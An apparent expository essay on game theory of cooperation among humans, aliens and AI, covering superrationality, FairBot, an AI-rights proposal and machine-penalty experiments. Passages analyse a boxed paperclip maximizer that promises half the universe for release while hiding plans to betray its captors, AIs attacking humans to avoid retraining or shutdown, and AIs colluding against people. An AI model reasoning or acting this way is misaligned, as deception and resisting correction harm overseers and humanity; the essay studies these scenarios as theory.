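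Extinction would surely be worse than ten Iraq wars. If it were a thousand times worse, the same formula would have humanity broadcast to less than one star in the whole survey. The rule also has humanity broadcast less as the reward for contact rises, and not at all once the reward exceeds a sixth of the loss from exploitation. This happens because de Vladar chooses how often to broadcast so that the average payoff is the same whether or not conditions favour broadcasting, which is a kind of hedge, rather than to maximize the expected payoff. If the stars all looked alike, a player maximizing expected payoff would broadcast to all of them or to none.

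The model also assumes that the aliens have the same payoffs as humanity. De Vladar defends this by arguing that sending a signal takes similar amounts of energy for everyone, but he admits that other civilizations are unlikely to be as young as ours. *Mutual detectability* (2020) does not assume this symmetry. It treats the search as a coordination game between cooperative players, in which one side may have more reason than the other to transmit first. Its calculations suggest that civilizations orbiting stars dimmer than the Sun have an incentive to signal to us, while we have none to signal to them. If such civilizations were common, silence would then be unlikely to last.

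### Fear without hostility

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) study the choice between attacking another civilization and leaving it alone. They argue that civilizations could destroy each other without wanting to. Words get their meaning from the way people use them in context, and two civilizations that exchange only signals over enormous distances have no shared context, so one might not understand the other's promise of peace.

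The two civilizations' payoffs come from a two-player model of the Cold War in which war is the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this means that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is as likely to attack as not. Two civilizations that would both prefer peace may therefore attack out of fear. As in an assurance game, cooperation can fail because the players don't trust each other, and having the same values would not make that problem easier to solve.

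*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) argues, more hopefully, that if we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many others we had not seen, and something must be stopping them from attacking. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) suggests fear of punishment. An attacker has to identify its target correctly, hit it, destroy its ability to retaliate and be sure that no undetected civilization will respond. Even if it is 95 percent sure of each, it can be only 81 percent sure of all four.

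These possible witnesses can affect whether striking first is the better choice. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) considers a civilization that knows its neighbour will keep attacking it, with a 99 percent chance of success each time. If nobody else is there, the civilization can expect to last 2.63 periods out of three by striking first and 1.91 by doing nothing. But if it thinks the chance that an unseen civilization will intervene is above about 45 percent, striking first is no longer sure to be better. The unseen civilization might destroy the neighbour whether or not the first civilization strikes, then help the first civilization if it had stayed peaceful and attack it if it had not. Dam examined sixteen studies of whether to strike first, nine of them about civilizations in space, and found that ten assumed a fixed list of players.

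### When nobody knows the payoffs

Humanity knew how many lives each outcome would save, so it could tell that defecting was its dominant choice against the paperclip maximizer without knowing the maximizer's goals. In a first contact we would not know even our own payoffs, since they would depend on what the aliens did after hearing from us. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that game theory favours staying hidden, but this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the risk of annihilation outweighs any benefit. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) does not calculate the expected value of contact, because nobody can estimate how likely contact is or how good or bad it would be.

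Knowing what the aliens wanted would not be enough to predict their choice. As *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* points out, what is rational for them also depends on how much risk they are willing to take, and a civilization may contain many institutions with different aims. One institution might greet humanity while another attacks.

One response is to sample many possible games, and *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging* describes a simulation of 100,000 two-player games with random human and alien payoffs from 0 to 100. Only about 700 of them should be prisoner's dilemmas, because 4 of the 576 ways the two players can rank the four outcomes have the right structure when either move can be the cooperative one. Real payoffs need not be random, though, and a shortage of something both sides want could make prisoner's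 dilemmas much more common.

Both sides in the simulation followed a rule that accounts for how likely the other player is to make the same choice. On average, humans did best when they put that likelihood at 50 percent and the aliens put it at 100 percent. The researchers therefore recommend sending messages that make us seem as similar to the aliens as possible, such as plain images with no information about human biology or history.

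In a prisoner's dilemma, following this advice means exploiting the aliens. Aliens who are certain that we will choose as they do will cooperate, since they prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but humans who think there is only an even chance of a match will defect. The researchers recognize that aliens may have worked this out too, and warn that a message suggesting that they are similar to us could be a sincere offer of cooperation or an attempt to exploit us.

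## Reasons to cooperate that do not need shared values

A player who doesn't care about her partner may still cooperate if it gets her more of what she wants. Humanity and the paperclip maximizer both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so each would gain if it could make the other's cooperation depend on its own. Repeated play can create this link. Similar ways of reasoning, source code that the other side can read, or contracts that a court will enforce may also create it.

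### Another round

Yudkowsky also imagined humanity and the maximizer playing many rounds, with millions of lives at stake in each instead of billions. Suppose nobody knows when the game will end, and the chance of another round is always the same. Defecting against a cooperator saves 3 million people, mutual cooperation saves 2 million and mutual defection saves 1 million. The threshold for Grim is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. The maximizer gets 3, 2 or 1 paperclips, so its threshold is also one half. If the chance of another round is three quarters, humanity can expect to save 8 million people by cooperating and 6 million by defecting.

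The two sides don't need to share any values, but each has to see what the other did and care enough about later rounds. A maximizer that valued a paperclip in the next round less than half as much as a paperclip now would defect even if another round were certain. Each side must also be able to retaliate. If the maximizer could destroy humanity while seizing the substance, it would have no retaliation to fear.

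### A hundred rounds

Yudkowsky's version lasts exactly 100 rounds, and both sides know this. If both cooperated in every round, humanity would save 200 million people and the maximizer would gain 200 paperclips, twice what they would get if both always defected. But by the same argument that applied to the two players at RAND, both should defect in the last round, and therefore in every round before it. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

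The argument needs stronger assumptions the further back it goes. In round 100, humanity should defect whatever it believes about the maximizer. In round 99, humanity has to know that the maximizer is rational and so will defect in round 100 whatever happens. In round 98, it also has to know that the maximizer knows that humanity is rational. By round 1, the argument needs 99 levels of such knowledge.

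The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden objected in 1989 that a player can break this chain. If humanity cooperates in round 1, the maximizer has seen something that the argument ruled out. It can no longer assume that humanity is rational, believes the maximizer to be rational, and so on, and without that assumption the argument doesn't predict what humanity will do next. The maximizer might conclude that humanity will return cooperation, in which case it should cooperate for most of the game. This doesn't prove that humanity should cooperate in round 1, because the maximizer might instead defect every time after concluding that humanity will cooperate with anyone.

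A small chance that the other player will return cooperation is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Suppose humanity thinks that the maximizer either follows Grim or always defects. Humanity could always defect, or it could follow Grim until the last round and then defect. If the maximizer follows Grim, the second plan saves 201 million people instead of 102 million. If the maximizer always defects, the second plan saves 99 million instead of 100 million. Humanity should therefore start by cooperating if it thinks the chance that the maximizer follows Grim is above 1 percent. In a game of ten rounds, the chance would have to be above 10 percent.

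Two superintelligences might have no such doubts about each other. Yudkowsky still rejects the conclusion that they must defect in all hundred rounds, or even in a one-round game. He would cooperate with a maximizer if he expected its choice to depend on his in the right way.

### Superrationality

The idea that one player's choice can be a guide to another's predates the paperclip maximizer. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a game he ran by post for twenty friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and that choice applied to their games with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. If everyone cooperated, they would get $57 each, and if everyone defected, $19 each. A lone defector would get $95 and the others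 $54 each. Hofstadter told his friends not to consult anyone and to make as much money for themselves as they could.

Hofstadter hoped that the players would reason as follows. Everyone faces the same problem and will solve it by reason alone. If a child in New Hampshire and a child in California both divide 507 by 13 correctly, they both get 39, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if reason gives an answer to the dilemma, all rational players will reach it, so they will all cooperate or all defect. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter calls players who reason like this "superrational".

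Of the first seven friends whose replies he describes, five defected. One of the two cooperators decided by flipping a coin. The defectors included Robert Axelrod, the political scientist known for showing how well cooperative strategies can do in repeated games. Axelrod saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once.

Perfect agreement is more than the argument needs. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as Row, whichever choice she makes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 3p to her. Defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if

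3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Against the paperclip maximizer, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Humanity should cooperate if p is above 3/4. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

The threshold falls as Rapoport's index rises. In the Santa Barbara experiment, it would have been 86 percent when the reward for mutual cooperation was $3 and 60 percent when it was $6. Superrational players would therefore cooperate more at higher rewards, as would players with guilt or a sense of reciprocity. So we can't tell from the rise in cooperation in that experiment which kind of player the students were.

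It matters that a player's partner is likely to match her whichever choice she makes. If nine people in ten defect for reasons of their own, a defector will match her partner 90 percent of the time but a cooperator will match hers only 10 percent, so this kind of agreement gives nobody a reason to cooperate.

### Evidence and causes

Sidney Nagel, another of Hofstadter's friends, wanted to cooperate and lost a night's sleep over it. But he defected, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does." Causal decision theorists, who think that a rational person chooses the act with the best effects, would agree with him. Row cannot change the other player's move, and she gets more by defecting whether that move is C or D. Her choice may be good evidence about the other player's, but it doesn't cause it, just as people carrying umbrellas are evidence of rain but don't make it rain.

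Hofstadter agrees that no influence passes between the players. He points out that two distant counties can vote alike in election after election without affecting each other. He and Nagel disagree about what a player is deciding. Nagel takes everyone else's choices as fixed and asks what he should add to them. Hofstadter's ideal player asks what reason recommends to anyone in her position, knowing that the answer will apply to the other player too.

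Hofstadter's argument is strongest when the players are two copies of one computer program with the same input. If the program doesn't choose at random, both copies make the same choice, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A causal decision theorist can reply that copies that get 3 are lucky that their partners cooperated, and that each would have got 5 if it alone had defected. But if this argument led one copy to defect, it would lead the other to defect too, and both would get 1.

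Philosophers have not settled this dispute. But even someone who agrees with Hofstadter about copies might have to defect against an AI or an alien, unless she had some reason to think her partner was at least 71 or 75 percent likely to make the same choice as her.

### Who is similar enough?

The players can reason alike without wanting the same things. Suppose a program calculates whether mutual cooperation or mutual defection would bring more of whatever it values, and then makes the corresponding move. One copy could value lives and another paperclips, and both would cooperate. They need to share only a way of making decisions, which includes recognizing that the other player decides in the same way.

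Players who are equally intelligent and agree about arithmetic may still choose differently, so those similarities alone don't give them a reason to cooperate. Hofstadter's friends were bright, spoke the same language and read the same letter. Yet among the first seven, each cooperator made the same choice as only one of the other six, and each defector made the same choice as four. At those rates, cooperating would earn an average of 50 cents per partner and defecting about $2.33. Seven replies are too few to establish much, but if friends of the same man could differ like this, we can hardly assume that an alien would choose as we do.

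An AI trained on human writing may think about the dilemma in a more human way than an alien would. That might not help, because people disagree about it. AI systems could find it much easier to match each other, especially if they are copies. They might then cooperate among themselves while defecting against us.

### Why a paperclip maximizer would not be generous

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, have developed a decision theory that recommends cooperating with a copy. It tells an agent to choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Some people have hoped that a superintelligent AI using this theory would leave humanity a share of the universe, but Soares thinks they have misunderstood the theory.

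An AI that valued only paperclips would cooperate only when this got it more paperclips. In a prisoner's dilemma with a rock that had the word "cooperate" written on it, the AI would defect, because the rock "cooperates" whatever the AI does. Soares argues that humanity would probably be in the rock's position.

Suppose people have locked up a paperclip maximizer, and it offers them half the universe in return for its release. They can't tell whether it will keep its word, but they think there is a 50 percent chance that it will. An expected quarter of the universe seems better than anything they would get from the next AI someone builds, so they let it out. But they would also have let out a treacherous AI that looked the same, so being honest would not have made the maximizer's release any more likely, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking its promise. It would expect more paperclips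 from being honest only if people were more than twice as likely to release it when it was going to keep its promise as when it was not.

To meet that condition, people would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to predict what it would do long after it had become far more intelligent than them. The AI would have a reason to make itself easy to understand, but a stronger reason to look trustworthy while hiding the part that would later betray them. Soares suspects that anyone who could see through this deception would know enough about minds to build an AI with good values, and so wouldn't need to bargain with a bad one.

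The argument is weaker against a smaller promise. If the AI offered only one percent of the universe, it would do better by being honest as long as a treacherous AI's chance of release was less than 99 percent of an honest one's. Soares considers a promise of a single star system, which is about one part in 10²⁴ of what the AI could reach. Even a minute chance that people had judged the AI correctly might then make it keep its word. He guesses that a superintelligence could rule out even that chance by studying its captors and seeing that they had looked in the wrong place. It would need to be sure that the chance was smaller than that of guessing 80 coin tosses in a row. This is a guess about a kind of mind that nobody has observed, so the argument gives us better reason to doubt that we would get half the universe than to conclude that we would get nothing.

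### Players who can read each other's code

In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to make one player's move depend on the other's. In his version of the game, each player writes a program to play for her, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Both players could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

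Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player changes her program in any way, the other program will defect, so she will get at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and care only about their own points. A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because the text of one program affects what the other does.

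Unfortunately, the program defects against anything written differently, even by one extra space. If an alien had the same idea but wrote it in another programming language, both programs would defect and we would each get 1 point.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. A program called FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though this seems circular because each is looking for a proof about the other.

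1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot will find in it a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate.
2. The first step follows from the programs' code. It is therefore possible to prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate."
3. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 applies to statements of this kind. If a system of arithmetic can prove that a claim would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the claim itself.
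4. So there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each of them finds it and cooperates.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programs are written differently, as long as their logical behaviour is the same. FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate, so it never gets the sucker's payoff as long as arithmetic proves nothing false.

A player choosing between FairBot and a program that always defects can pick FairBot without trusting her opponent. If her opponent has chosen the program that always defects, she gets 1 point either way, and if her opponent has chosen FairBot, she gets 3 points instead of 1. In the assurance game, by contrast, she needed to believe that the other player would probably cooperate.

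FairBot would also cooperate with Soares's rock, which a selfish player would rather exploit. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

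These results depend on unusual transparency. Each program must be able to read all of the other's code, and the players must not be able to replace their programs afterwards. Both programs also need enough time to find the proof. A FairBot that searched forever would never make a move against a defector, so a practical version has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and the limit must be high enough to include the proof it needs. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, consist of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove what one of them will do. Researchers have, however, begun to test how such models play when they can read each other's code.

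People don't have source code to show. If humanity could read the maximizer's program but the maximizer could not read humanity's intentions, cooperation might even be harder. If humanity saw that the maximizer was about to cooperate, it would be tempted to defect to save another billion people. The maximizer could expect this, so it would have no reason to cooperate unless humanity could commit itself to cooperating too.

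### Trade instead of war

A court can hold people to their agreements without being able to read their minds. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using contracts to keep the peace between humans and AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan ahead and have goals of their own. Under present law, such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. The company would prefer an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80 percent to one whose goals overlap by 40 percent, so it would want to shut down or retrain the second. That AI couldn't then achieve its goals, so it would have a reason to stop the company and any government that might take the company's side.

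People and an AI can each attack the other or ignore it. Retraining the AI counts as an attack, and so does anything the AI does to stop people from pursuing their goals.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein chose them assuming that a successful attacker gains resources, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that the situation could also be an assurance game or Chicken, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. Strategies like Grim can't help here, because each side attacks to disable the other for good.

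A law against deleting AIs is one possible remedy. Humans would still make the AIs work for them, but less harshly, so that the AIs got 1,500 for obeying and the humans got 3,500. The AIs would then obey, since fighting back would get them only 1,000. This works only if the humans can give the AIs more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, which would be impossible if a lone attacker could get only 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would also lose whatever these rights gave the AIs, so the AIs might reasonably expect humans to take the rights away again.

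A contract not to attack would be no better, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts instead. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. Without a court, this is a small prisoner's dilemma, because each party is tempted to take what the other delivers and give nothing back. Each gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if neither does, but if only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If the victim can sue for damages, a broken contract leaves each party with 2, so both do better by keeping their word and getting 3. AIs would also need the right to own property, because otherwise people could confiscate what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them or their property.

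A trade is worth only 3 to each party, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack. But the parties can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001.

This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein recognize. Suppose that lasting peace is worth V to each side. A side that thinks the other will trade with probability q can expect qV from trading and 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q) from attacking. Trading is better if

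q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

Each side has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other will cooperate if peace is worth 5,001, but only 17 percent sure if it is worth 10,000. To build trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. Humans would then be giving up something they could have kept, which should make their peaceful intentions more believable.

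The value of peace depends heavily on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their calculation and write that including it would in general only mean more trades were needed. But if each trade has a probability δ of leading to another, the expected value of trading is 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is 3,000, and further trades can't raise it. The condition may not be hard to meet if AIs and humans make millions of trades a year, since little can go wrong in the short time between trades. On the other hand, the model keeps the reward for attacking at 5,000, even though trade makes both sides richer and so increases what an attacker could gain.

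Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely among humans. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. This is encouraging, but Hindu and Muslim merchants had much in common besides trade, and neither group could have managed entirely without other people.

### When one side no longer needs the other

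The most serious problem for the proposal is that AIs might eventually have nothing to gain from us. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument would then fail, but they think that point could be much further off than people expect, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. Although the lawyer is faster, doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

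In the same way, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers, even if it could do the job better itself. This would depend on what it was short of. If it was short of computer chips, it could save them for finding primes and pay people in something it had plenty of. If it was short of energy, people would be using up what it needed, and it would do better to take over the power stations and let the people starve.

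Comparative advantage shows that an AI could gain more by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but not that it would gain more by trading with them than by getting rid of them. The lawyer hires the accountant partly because she isn't free to seize the accountant's house and replace her with a better accountant. An AI that was free to do this would compare the value of people's work with the value of everything they own and consume.

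The danger could also affect behaviour long before AIs became self-sufficient. If both sides knew when AIs would stop needing people, they would know which trade would be the last worth making. The AIs would attack then, so humans would want to attack just before, and the AIs before that. Backward induction would lead both sides to attack immediately. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires a game with no fixed end. Uncertainty about the date would help, but only if the end seemed distant enough for future trade to be worth more than an attack now.

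A large enough imbalance of power also removes every other reason to cooperate. Suppose an AI could defeat humanity at so little loss to itself that it would get 4,500 from a war in which both sides attacked, compared with 3,000 if they ignored each other. The AI would then prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so it would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. It would gain nothing from playing a strategy like Grim, matching our choice or submitting FairBot, because these can help a player only by replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation.

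An AI that would probably win a war against humanity can still have reason to prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would rather divide the whole peacefully. If the AI's chance of winning were 95 percent, it could expect 76 percent from fighting and humanity 4 percent. A peaceful division that gave humanity between 4 and 24 percent would still be better for both. Humanity loses all its bargaining power only when the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting.

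But there might be no such division that both sides could rely on. An AI that was growing stronger could accept 76 percent today and demand more tomorrow. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack while they still could. The right to earn and own property might even help the AI grow stronger faster, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant it rights only on the condition that it did neither without human oversight. An AI that could lose its property for breaking the law would have a reason to obey, but a weak one if breaking the law would soon put it beyond the reach of the courts.

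They also suggest ensuring that war would remain very damaging. Humans could prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. People can live without such chips more easily than AIs can, so losing production would harm the AIs more than us. The threat would work only while the AIs could neither disable the system nor make the chips elsewhere.

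## Experiments on whether people value a machine's payoff

In cooperation games, people often cooperate less with a computer program than with another person. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls this difference the "machine penalty" and describes it as a recurrent finding. People may cooperate because they care what their partner gets, and care less about what a machine gets. They may also expect machines to defect, and so defect to protect themselves.

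### What a machine earns

A human partner who plays for money keeps the payoff, but a program's earnings may go to the person who wrote it, to another volunteer or to nobody. An experimenter can write the program to collect as many points as possible or to choose at random. A program that chooses at random has no preferences and therefore no utilities.

Most people seem to distinguish between having a goal and benefiting from reaching it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, cite a survey in which 299 people rated statements from 0 (definitely disagree) to 100 (definitely agree). On average, they rated the statement that machines need or desire money at 26, and the same statement about humans at 83. But they gave an average rating of 65 to the statement that machines behave as if they desire money because someone programmed them that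 way.

If nobody receives the machine's earnings, even a perfect altruist has no reason to give up any money to increase them. She should defect against the machine, as a selfish player would, although she might cooperate with a human in a game with the same payoffs.

### The same games with a human and with an AI

For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played one game once. In the prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S were 100, 70, 30 and 0 points, and each point was worth two cents.

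Half of the 201 players in this game played with another participant. The researchers told the others that their partner was AI software that made its own choices, and that its developers wanted it to be sensitive to outcomes in the way people are. In fact the software cooperated at random, as often as the human players had cooperated with each other. The instructions said that participants' own points would be converted into money, but didn't mention the AI's points, which nobody received.

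Forty-nine percent cooperated with a human and 36 percent with the AI.

An altruist who puts a weight of w on her partner's points needs the same w whatever she expects her partner to do. If he cooperates, cooperating is better for her when

70 + 70w > 100, which means w > 3/7, or about 0.43.

If he defects, cooperating is better when

100w > 30 + 30w, which again means w > 3/7.

In both cases she gives up 30 points and her partner gains 70. Moderate altruism turned the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into Chicken, but this game remains a prisoner's dilemma until altruism is strong enough to make cooperation dominant.

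A simple altruist's choice should therefore not depend on what they expect their partner to do, but the participants' choices depended on it strongly. Of those who expected a human partner to cooperate, 71 percent cooperated. The counts that Karpus and colleagues report imply that only 17 percent of those who expected a human to defect did. With the AI, the figures were 54 and 16 percent. People who expected defection cooperated about equally often with the AI and the human, so nearly all the difference in cooperation between the two came from people who expected their partner to cooperate.

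### Exploitation or distrust?

Karpus and colleagues started with two explanations for a machine penalty. People might distrust machines, or they might trust machines to cooperate but be more willing to exploit that cooperation than they would be with a person. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked participants what they expected their partner to do, and had other people play three more games.

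| Game | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Trust game, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants' expectations of humans and of AI did not differ significantly in any game. In the prisoner's dilemma they were slightly less optimistic about the AI, which accounts for about 4 of the 13 percentage points between the cooperation rates with humans (49 percent) and with the AI (36 percent). If they had cooperated with the AI as often as people with the same expectations cooperated with a human, the rate with the AI would have been 45 percent.

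The Trust game is a more direct test. The first mover can end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second mover, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first mover. The second mover knows that her partner has already trusted her, so she runs no risk of being exploited. Yet only 34 percent of second movers cooperated when the first mover was an AI, compared with 75 percent when the first mover was human.

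A second mover who returns cooperation gives up 30 points and her partner gains 70, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so if people cooperated out of simple altruism, the cooperation rate should be the same in both games. The rates were almost the same with the AI (36 and 34 percent), but with a human the rate rose from 49 to 75 percent. People seem to feel they owe something to a person who has trusted them, and much less to a machine that has made the same move.

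The payoffs in Chicken were the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection gave both players nothing and a lone cooperator got 20. Distrust should therefore increase cooperation, because someone who thinks the AI is likely to defect does better by cooperating. But people cooperated with the AI less than with a human.

The Stag Hunt tests whether people just enjoy beating machines. Two cooperators got 100 points each, while a defector got 50 whatever her partner did. Defecting against a cooperator would leave her ahead, 50 to 0, but with 50 points fewer than if she had cooperated. Few people defected. Cooperation was slightly lower with the AI than with humans, but the difference was not statistically significant, and distrust of the AI would also have lowered it.

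The evidence is weaker for the games in which both players moved at the same time. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With two-tailed tests, the results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken would just miss statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. When they repeated two of the games with 636 new participants, people again exploited the AI in the Trust game, but the result for Chicken was less clear. The most reliable result is that Americans often take advantage of a machine that they know has already cooperated.

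In the Trust game, a first mover who cooperates may only be hoping to earn more, so a final experiment used a game in which the partner could not earn more by cooperating. The participant moved first and could pass the decision to her partner. The partner could then take a safe payoff or hand the decision back to her and risk a loss. If the partner handed it back, she could either take $2 and leave the partner with nothing or take $1 and give the partner $1. Forty-three percent shared with a human and 22 percent with the AI. Those who took everything felt less guilty when the partner was the AI.

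Simple altruism is a poor explanation even for the 43 percent. An altruist would give up a dollar so that someone else gets a dollar only if she valued his money more than her own. An inequality-averse player would share if her guilt was above one half, and Fehr and Schmidt estimate that 40 percent of people have that much guilt, which is close to the 43 percent.

### Japan and the United States

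For *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) translated the instructions for the prisoner's dilemma and the Trust game and recruited 600 people in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 percent cooperated with a human and 42 percent with the AI. In the Trust game, 66 percent of second movers returned a human's cooperation and 56 percent returned the AI's.

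This doesn't show that the Japanese participants treated the two partners equally. Across both games, among those who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69 percent cooperated with a human and 61 percent with the AI. If a difference of that size is real, the experiment had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. The better evidence that the machine penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States comes from the Trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the two countries could easily be due to chance.

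The two groups also played at different times. Karpus and colleagues had collected the American data in early 2019, before the pandemic, while the Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021. Timing probably doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the Americans who repeated the Trust game in 2020 still exploited the AI.

Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7, compared with 1.5 for Americans who had exploited a human. These ratings leave out anyone who didn't exploit their partner because of guilt, so they can't show how much guilt affected people's choices. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues also suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to imagine a human who gains or loses from what the AI earns.

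### Who gets the money?

Experimenters usually don't tell participants what happens to a machine's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues read the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine partners and found that 132 left this out. The other 28 used four different rules between them.

Von Schenk and colleagues ran an online experiment to test whether the rule matters. It involved 1,198 Americans, of whom 899 made decisions. Each decision-maker chose thirty times between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for her. In half of the games the partner was passive, and in the rest the partner had already made a move that was either kind or unkind to her. The researchers varied whether the partner was a human or a machine, and what they told participants about the machine's earnings.

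| Partner, and who gets the partner's earnings | Earlier experiments | Generous choices | Estimated guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, who keeps them | – | 30% | 0.35 |
| Machine, another participant gets them | 7 | 24% | 0.24 |
| Machine, its programmer gets them | 2 | 24% | 0.25 |
| Machine, which keeps them | 14 | 13% | about 0 |
| Machine, nobody gets them | 5 | 9% | about 0 |
| Machine, participants not told | 132 | 14% | about 0 |

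Generosity fell by about 6 percentage points when a machine that earned money for another participant replaced the human partner. It fell by another 15 points when no one received the machine's earnings, so the lack of a human beneficiary accounted for most of the total drop.

The last column shows guilt as Fehr and Schmidt define it. On average, people would give up about 53 pence for a poorer human partner to gain a pound, and about 31 pence if the money went to a human through a machine. They would give up almost nothing if no human received the money. Their dislike of earning less than their partner was about the same in every treatment.

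These estimates fit what Americans did in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0. In that game, an inequality-averse player will cooperate with a cooperator only if their guilt is above 0.3. The average guilt towards a human is just above this, and the average guilt towards a machine is below it, even when a human gets the machine's earnings. But individuals vary widely, so the averages can't be used to predict what percentage will cooperate.

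People who had no information about where the money went behaved much like those who knew that the machine kept it. When von Schenk and colleagues asked them afterwards who they thought got the money, 42 percent said nobody. Only 18 percent of 150 people who read the same instructions but did not play thought so. Players may have believed that nobody got the money because this made it easier to take more for themselves.

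That makes the American prisoner's dilemma harder to interpret, because its instructions also left out the AI's earnings. Some participants may have cared about the people behind a machine but persuaded themselves that there weren't any. In some of the repeated Trust games, though, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it. They may have felt less sympathy for an institution than they would have for a person.

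### An agent that plays for a person

If people cooperate less with machines mainly because no one receives the machine's payoff, they should cooperate almost as much with a machine that earns money for someone as they do with a human. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, working paper 2025, journal version 2026) tested this in the laboratory with an artificial agent that acted like a human and on behalf of one.

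In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. But when the game lasted a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent. They were also more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate, even though a person would bear the loss.

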